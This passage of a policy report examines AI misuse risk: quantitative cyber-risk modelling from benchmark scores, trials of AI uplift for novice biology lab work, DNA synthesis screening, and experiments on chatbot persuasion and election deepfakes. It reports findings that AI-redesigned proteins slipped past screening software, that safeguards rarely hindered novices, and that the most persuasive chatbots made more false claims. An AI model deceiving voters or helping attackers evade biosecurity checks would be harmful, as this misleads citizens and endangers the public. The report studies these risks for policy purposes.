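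### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI, a research organization, has tried to build such risk models for AI misuse. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), considered a criminal group attacking a large company and focused on one step, creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

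Cybersecurity experts then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The easiest of the five had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. After discussing and revising their answers, they put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

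Experts convert a benchmark score into a probability by judging what the score means. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts also disagreed widely.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, puts this step into complete risk models. Its nine models range from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Each is a Bayesian network that multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Benchmark scores inform the estimates of all four factors. In the earlier example, with 1,000 attempts a year and $2 million of damage per success, a 5% overall success rate means $100 million of damage a year. If AI raises the chance of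 success at the malware step from 25% to 35%, the total becomes $140 million. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, it becomes $280 million.

The researchers asked the experts for a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity, to represent their uncertainty. A computer then drew values from those ranges many times and recalculated the damage each time, producing a spread of possible totals.

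The estimates depend on judgment at nearly every stage. The researchers chose which nine attacks to include and estimated the damage without AI from poor data, since criminals don't publish their failures. When no suitable benchmark existed for a step, such as deceiving an employee, they still used hacking exercises. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models. For the others, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human checked the answers. Where both human and simulated experts made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

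In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, the expected damage appeared to fall, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the researchers' initial ones, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In an online discussion of SaferAI's work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic guessed that describing an AI model to experts in detail and asking them directly about the outcome would work better. SaferAI replied that it was adding other evidence, such as simulated attacks and incident records.

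Benchmarks also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench in late 2025. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reported that the top score had reached about 93% by July 2026, and they rejected Cybench as an indicator for that reason. The situation that the SaferAI researchers had treated as a possible future has nearly arrived, and the score can't rise much more to reflect any further increase in danger.

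Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological weapons but found too little evidence to produce a numerical estimate. They divided an attack into six stages. AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, and less with those that require materials or practical skill. If, for example, planning succeeds 20% of the time and three physical stages succeed 10% of the time each, the overall chance is 0.02%. AI that raised the planning figure to 80% would quadruple the overall chance, but only to 0.08%. The chance would be higher if an attacker had several ways to complete a physical stage, or if AI began to help with the practical work too.

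SaferAI intends its method to cover harmful manipulation as well, but has tested it mostly on cyberattacks. A risk model of election interference would have to include the probability that a fake recording changes the result, but nobody can observe whether one has.

### Thresholds in other industries and in AI

Some industries set a limit on how likely a disaster may be. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. For 10,000 planes flying continuously, that is less than one failure about every 11 years. A manufacturer can calculate whether it meets the limit because it has failure records for the parts.

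AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, without saying how much risk they would accept. They also describe these abilities in vague words like "significantly". A few thresholds do include numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists Magic, which would act if its model made attacks ten times cheaper, and Meta, which refers to software flaws an expert team would need at least a month to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The EU's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

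The differences mattered for two models released in April 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified its cyber abilities as "High" and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. But according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it. They propose a common minimum, under which any model that can complete the whole attack with a fixed amount of computing would need stronger safeguards.

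They also estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, and compare this with the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe. The comparison is rather misleading, as they acknowledge, because California counts the damage from one incident, while 73% of their total comes from phishing, routine malware and other common crimes. Most of the inputs are also their own assumptions, and the estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders. They therefore base the threshold on the simulated attack and use the harm estimate only to explain why the threshold matters.

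A legislature could instead limit the risk directly, as aviation rules do. If it allowed an AI developer to add no more than ten expected deaths a year through epidemics that kill 100,000 people, the developer could raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic by at most 0.01 percentage points. The forecasters in the institute's second survey could not agree on the total risk to within a factor of 200, so an inspector could not reliably decide whether the developer had met the limit. A threshold based on a test measures danger less directly, but different inspectors would get roughly the same result.

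### Risk, uncertainty and false precision

Some critics think it is a mistake to attach numbers to these harms at all. They distinguish risk, such as that of car crashes, where there is a sound basis for a probability, from uncertainty, where there isn't. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that for some AI technologies we can't calculate either the probability or the size of the harm.

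Fry adds that risk figures contain value judgments about whose interests count. SaferAI's cyber study, for example, measures all harm in dollars for simplicity, so an attack that costs a bank $50 million counts far more than one that closes a small clinic, whatever happens to the patients.

A related objection is that a precise figure makes a guess seem more authoritative than it is. The estimate that AI could raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% is the median answer from 46 people, most of whom misjudged when AI would pass the test in question, but a legislator may read it as something like a medical statistic.

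SaferAI's researchers reply that disagreement is easier to see when experts use numbers. If one expert says that AI "significantly" helps criminals and another says that it helps "somewhat", they may or may not disagree. If one says 35% and the other 65%, they clearly disagree and can look for the reason. A prediction that damage will increase tenfold is also easier to prove wrong than a prediction that it will increase "significantly". This is a good argument for publishing estimates among specialists, but a less persuasive one for putting a single figure in a law.

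Another reply is that legislators have to decide either way, and a decision not to regulate also assumes a probability. In the earlier break-even example, a $1 billion regime that removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1%. A legislature that rejects this regime because of its cost is in effect betting that the chance is lower, even if it calls the chance unknowable. It might have other reasons to say no, such as doubt that the regime would work.

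The legislature needs to know only whether the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is above or below 1%, which takes less knowledge than a forecast. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would do about that much harm if each life is valued at $10 million. About three quarters of the forecasters in the second survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak on that scale at 1% or less, so by most of their estimates the regime would not be worth $1 billion a year. If it cost $100 million a year instead, the break-even chance would be 0.1%, and the median forecast of 0.2% to 0.3% would justify it. A duty to test models and report the results might cost that little, but no one has measured whether it would remove a tenth of the risk, as this calculation assumes.

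## Experiments on help with biological weapons, and the biosecurity law in place

The trial whose result the forecasters misjudged is the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do the kind of hands-on laboratory work a biological attack would need. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques.

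The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

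The completion rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it represent just four and five people. The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

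### What the trial can exclude

Only nine people finished, so the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. The result makes it very unlikely that close to 40% of such beginners could have finished with these models' help. But the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI doubled the odds of success, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. An 80% chance would require roughly 650 participants by the usual formula, more than four times as many as the trial had.

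The researchers also used a Bayesian model to pool the results of all five tasks, including two simpler ones outside the core sequence. They estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

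A modest gain on each task can compound into a larger gain over a whole project. A beginner with a 30% chance of completing each of three independent tasks has a 2.7% chance of completing all three. Multiplying each task's chance by 1.42 raises the chance of completing all three to 7.7%. The trial showed no such gain in completed sequences, but it was too small to rule one out.

The trial's conditions also made the task easier in some ways and harder in others than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask other people for help. Trained biologists who use AI are a separate worry, and the trial provides no evidence about them because it tested only beginners.

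### Tests on paper and on screen

Results on written tests are much more alarming. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. On a similar test about human pathogens, every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference score. The same report cautions that the virology test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

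These tests examine the model alone, whereas Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people using models, on a computer rather than at a laboratory bench. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems for up to 13 hours, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's summary gives the increase as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio.

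This is still a large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Those with AI also outscored the experts, who worked without it. On most of the tests, however, the best model alone scored higher than novices using AI. The novices were apparently asking the wrong questions or overruling correct answers.

Only ten people took the written tests in this study, alternating between working with AI and without it. On one long virology design task, AI made no clear difference (53% with it, 58% without). Everyone had already received the key scientific paper for that task, which suggests that part of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding the right source.

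Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work. That conclusion seems too strong, because the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so its questions gave less cause for refusal than a request for a weapon would.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials showed that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave novices notable help with acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But they note that earlier uplift studies had samples of only around eight to ten people. Hong and colleagues point out that the few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were equally small.

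### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that an expert wrote the test questions in technical language and included the facts that matter. A beginner with a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter, and may not recognize a wrong answer from the model. Some of the skill is also physical. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

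*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence that participants were held back by more than a lack of manual skill, which smarter chatbots would do little to fix. The analysis, by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including on which pieces of DNA to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so at least one cause of the null result is already diminishing.

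Better advice does not guarantee better results in the laboratory, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest equivalent is *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test of judgment by the company Gamow Labs. AI agents were given the evidence available at the time of 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics records, and had to choose what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a beginner working alone would not know which hint to give.

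The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence about the models people can use now. Although the written tests are current, they probably overstate how much a beginner could do with the answers.

### Where developers place their own models

OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biology since July 2025. Its safety framework uses this level for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI applied the level as a precaution and did not claim to have shown that its models could give such help. Anthropic has two relevant thresholds, one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for new kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower one.

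These are self-assessments. Each company sets its own threshold, chooses the tests and judges the result. It has a commercial reason to find that a model falls below a threshold that would delay its release. But it may also gain from finding that a model crosses the threshold, since that can make the company seem careful or the model seem unusually capable.

The laboratory trial doesn't refute these classifications. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training, Hindustan Times reports. The AI group in the trial could use Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had already applied its stricter safeguards, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out such help either.

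### Which steps of an attack the law covers

Biosecurity law is much older than chatbots, and most of it concerns physical things.

| Existing law | Step of an attack it covers | Does it bind an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, producing and stockpiling weapons | Not directly; it binds states |
| US criminal law | Making or possessing an agent for use as a weapon, and knowingly helping | Only if the developer knows or intends |
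| Select-agent rules | Obtaining and keeping listed pathogens and toxins | Only if it holds them itself |
| Export controls | Sending listed materials, equipment and know-how abroad | Possibly, for unpublished technical information |
| Screening of DNA orders | Buying synthetic genetic material | No |

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires its member states to ban biological weapons on their own territory. It has no inspectors, so it depends on each country's criminal law.

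The American statutes on biological and chemical weapons rarely apply to AI developers, because they require knowledge of the crime. Another federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, which is closer to what a chatbot might do. But it applies only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the student plans one.

The select-agent rules apply earlier, requiring American laboratories that hold any of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, secure them and submit staff to background checks. This makes theft harder, but an attacker who built a virus from synthetic DNA would not need to steal one. In July 2026, the White House added a policy on high-risk biological research that calls for monitoring the dangers of AI. The director of the National Institutes of Health described the people the policy holds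 accountable as researchers, institutions and funders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Export controls have the broadest coverage of know-how, but they generally exempt published information, which is the source of much of what a chatbot can provide. They can also be more up to date than domestic law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, where the export statute covers synthetic DNA but the statute on domestic use lists only natural pathogens. A dangerous synthetic sequence could therefore need a license for export but not for use within the country.

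### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. A supplier that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the material is for. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recounts that someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006 without adequate checks. The industry responded with a common protocol, but participation remained largely voluntary for decades. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and notes that a company that skips screening may win the order.

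The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. It arrived on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as workable, with real penalties. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The same purchasing rule applies to benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software has not authorized.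 Recipients that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and an attacker is unlikely to have any either. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to. A future administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part of the work depends on funding it may not get.

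Scientists interviewed by *Science* raised further doubts, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that buyers could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the new requirements do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

Congress could close the funding gap. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen all orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Fines would reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The House has a similar bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, and any bill still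 pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, addresses all suppliers and users, whoever funds them, and in that respect goes further than the American policy (*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). But it lacks the penalties that come with American research money. In the EU, the European Commission has included screening in its biotechnology legislation (ARI (2026)), and *Closing the implementation gap* argues for a single set of rules across the member states. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it (*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). Hopkins thinks American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

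### When AI redesigns the sequence

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers. In computer tests reported in *Science* in October 2025, the software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned so that their sequences looked different. The researchers did not show that these designs would be dangerous in reality, but they had found a real gap, and the screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out (Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*).

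Supporters of existing law can fairly claim this as a success, since researchers found a weakness, told the companies and let them repair it before it became public, without an AI statute. But the fix protects only against orders placed with suppliers that install it, and in 2025 no binding rule required every supplier to do so. The weakness was also found because these researchers chose to look for it. The new American policy is better in this respect, since NIST is supposed to test the software by trying to defeat it.

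### Materials or models

Supporters of controlling materials have a strong practical argument. Someone who wants dangerous knowledge can try another chatbot, download a model with no filters or go to a library, but they cannot download a virus. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) make this argument in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial. Controls on DNA also apply where AI seems to help least, since Anterola and colleagues found that AI helps more with planning an attack than with carrying out its physical stages.

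The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). They gave up little by supporting it, because the duties would fall on another industry. But leaders of American DNA companies, which would have to do the screening, signed it too.

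The counterargument is that these controls date from a time when few people knew what to do with the material. Suppose 20 people in a decade have the skill to turn a dangerous order into a weapon, and screening stops 90% of them, so two get through. If AI raises the number of people with that skill to 200, the same screening lets 20 through, as many as would have got through before AI with no screening. To keep the number at two, screening would have to stop 99%.

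That asks a lot of the present system. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, and 90% of those recognized dangerous sequences, 28% of suppliers could still let a dangerous order through. The funder also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers those are. The Senate bill describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy (U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*).

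How much this matters depends on how many people AI equips, which the laboratory trial tried to measure. If AI multiplies the chance of success on each task by about 1.4, better screening could probably offset most of the effect. If newer models help much more, controls on materials would still be necessary, but the models would also need safeguards such as filters and checks on who is using them. RAND's researchers think no single safeguard is enough (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*). Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more.

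There is a good case for screening all DNA orders regardless of how much AI helps attackers, because screening would also hinder an attacker who never used AI. The case for new duties on AI developers is less certain. It is strongest for a duty to test models, because no biosecurity law in force requires anyone to find out whether a new model helps beginners in a laboratory.

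## Synthetic media and elections: persuasion experiments against election records

Public evidence on AI and biological weapons comes mostly from laboratories, written tests and surveys. For elections, there is also evidence from real use, because campaigns and pranksters already use AI to influence voters. No one has convincingly shown that AI changed the result of a real election, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot changes political opinions more than a campaign advertisement usually does.

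### Persuasion by conversation

The largest experiments tested persuasion by argument rather than by forged media. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, December 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, on a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The shift toward Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

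A shift in these points does not necessarily change a vote. If 0 means certain support for Trump and 100 certain support for Harris, someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. An average shift of 3.9 points could change many votes or hardly any, depending on how many people were near the middle. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told Scientific American that the effect in the US was not huge, though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

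In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a companion study in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Much of this effect came from reading a good argument. According to the accepted manuscript, a single 200-word AI message moved opinion by 6.1 to 6.9 points, and conversation added about three more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

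Most of the persuasion came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, although people seem to fear this technique most. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points. The researchers also had a version of GPT-4o choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an ordinary GPT-4o from 2024. By the study's estimates, both models were trained with fewer than the 10^26 operations at which American state laws begin to apply.

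The most persuasive models were also the least accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model using every persuasive technique would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would also get nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

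But the errors may not be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Rand thinks that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. He told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). If that is right, a law against false claims would make chatbots more accurate without making them much less persuasive.

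### Beating the debating champions

In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. They exchanged text messages with members of the public, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

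AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them improved their results by about one point, which could be chance. The AI had been writing 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

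In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The experiment measured actual behavior, though giving away part of a small bonus is a modest test of it.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

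In two American studies, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that customized or interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study was much larger, so it is probably the better guide to whether conversation helps, but the American result is a reason for caution about how much it helps.

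Reach is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to win an election this way. The participants were paid to talk about politics, for a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 political experiments, and few voters would do that for free. Suppose a state has 5 million voters and a campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot. If two in every 100 of those people switch candidates, that is 2,000 voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 0.08% of the total, and the opposing campaign could offset that with its own chatbot.

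None of these experiments tested fake media. A chatbot has to hold someone's attention through an argument, whereas a forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe needs only a few seconds and may reach people who never chose to discuss politics. The recording persuades by making people believe in an event that didn't happen, so a journalist who exposes it may undo some of the effect. The chatbot results are therefore poor evidence for or against the persuasive power of deepfakes.

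### What happened in 2024

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that many experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud flooding voters. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, with no sign that they had changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. For most of the rest, they thought someone could have made something equally misleading without AI at little cost.

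Such counts include only what journalists and researchers noticed, so a fake recording that circulated in private messaging groups would probably be missing. Still, a forgery that nobody in public life heard about would have had to reach a great many people to swing a national election.

The best-known American case was a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice. Thousands of voters heard it on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. It urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned it, later said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the call didn't change the winner, but no one knows how many people it kept at home.

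Romania's case was far more serious, although AI's role in it is less clear. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had barely registered in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on December 6. Intelligence documents released by the government described coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and undeclared campaign money. The court also mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. But the published evidence did not identify a deepfake that misled voters, or establish how many votes the campaign as a whole moved.

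The Romanian case is evidence that suspected online manipulation can lead a court to cancel an election, which is a severe harm in itself. It is weaker evidence that AI can overturn an election, although people cite it as proof, because most of the methods in the documents would have been available without generative AI.

### The midterms of November 2026

The 2026 American midterm elections provided a much larger record. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found about $50,000 worth of AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. By early October 2026 it had found 220 ads worth over $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). After the election it estimated the total at $187 million or more. These figures are probably too low, because it is often hard to tell whether an ad used AI.

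More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that strategists from both parties said the ads had not been pivotal or memorable. One reason may be that so many were absurd. An ad in Michigan, for example, showed a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies plotting inside a Trojan horse.

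Other ads were more lifelike. The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* describes one from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. It shows his opponent, James Talarico, scrawling in a Bible with crayons and calling himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", a scene Talarico never filmed. In Georgia, Representative Mike Collins's campaign made a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appeared to admit that he had only seen a farm on Instagram.

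The strategists gave an informed opinion but did not measure the ads' effect. Paxton won his primary after an ad supporting him showed his Republican rival dancing with a Democrat, then lost to Talarico after running several deepfakes. Crediting AI with the first result would imply blaming it for the second, and neither inference is sound. For example, a losing candidate might have lost by more without the ads. The midterms also did not test the worst case, a convincing forgery released too late for anyone to expose it.

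### Why nobody can measure one fake

If the winner's margin in the same state of 5 million voters were 10,000 votes, a fake recording would have changed the result if it made just over 5,000 people, or about one voter in 1,000, switch to the winner.

To detect this, a pollster would have to pick up a shift of 0.1 percentage points. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a change that small between two separate polls requires nearly four million people in each, which is most of the electorate. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Interviewing the same people twice would require fewer people, but the pollster would have to start before the fake appeared, and no one knows when that will be.

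Even a perfect poll would not show what caused a late shift in support, because in the last two days of a campaign candidates also hold rallies, newspapers publish scandals and parties remind their supporters to vote. A researcher could compare people who saw the fake with people who didn't, but platforms show content to those most likely to engage with it, so the two groups would differ from the start. Choosing at random who sees the fake would solve this problem, but no ethics committee would allow it for a real forgery in a real election.

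The lack of proof that deepfakes change elections is therefore evidence mainly against very large effects, which would show up in polls and results. A shift of a few thousand votes could go undetected and still decide a close race.

### What the law did to the robocaller

The New Hampshire call comes closest to a test of existing law because investigators quickly found the person responsible. He faced three proceedings, and the company that carried the calls faced another.

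| Proceeding | Main legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission against Kramer | False caller ID | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| Federal Communications Commission against Lingo Telecom, the carrier | Failure to verify caller ID properly | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| State criminal trial of Kramer | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all counts, June 2025 |
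| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Voter intimidation and robocall law | Default judgment against Kramer, with a few thousand dollars for each voter |

Supporters of existing law can point out that none of this needed an AI statute. Kramer's $6 million fine was for making the calls appear to come from a local political figure's telephone number, which federal law already prohibited whether or not the voice was fake.

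The same fact is a weakness, because if he had posted the recording on social media, there would have been no caller ID to falsify and no carrier to pay a settlement. At the criminal trial, the defense argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and the jury acquitted him. The fine came eight months after the call and the verdict nearly 17 months after it. Penalties like these may deter an American consultant with a business to lose, but they would not deter a foreign intelligence service, and they come too late to help a candidate with two days left before the vote.

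### Bans, labels and free speech

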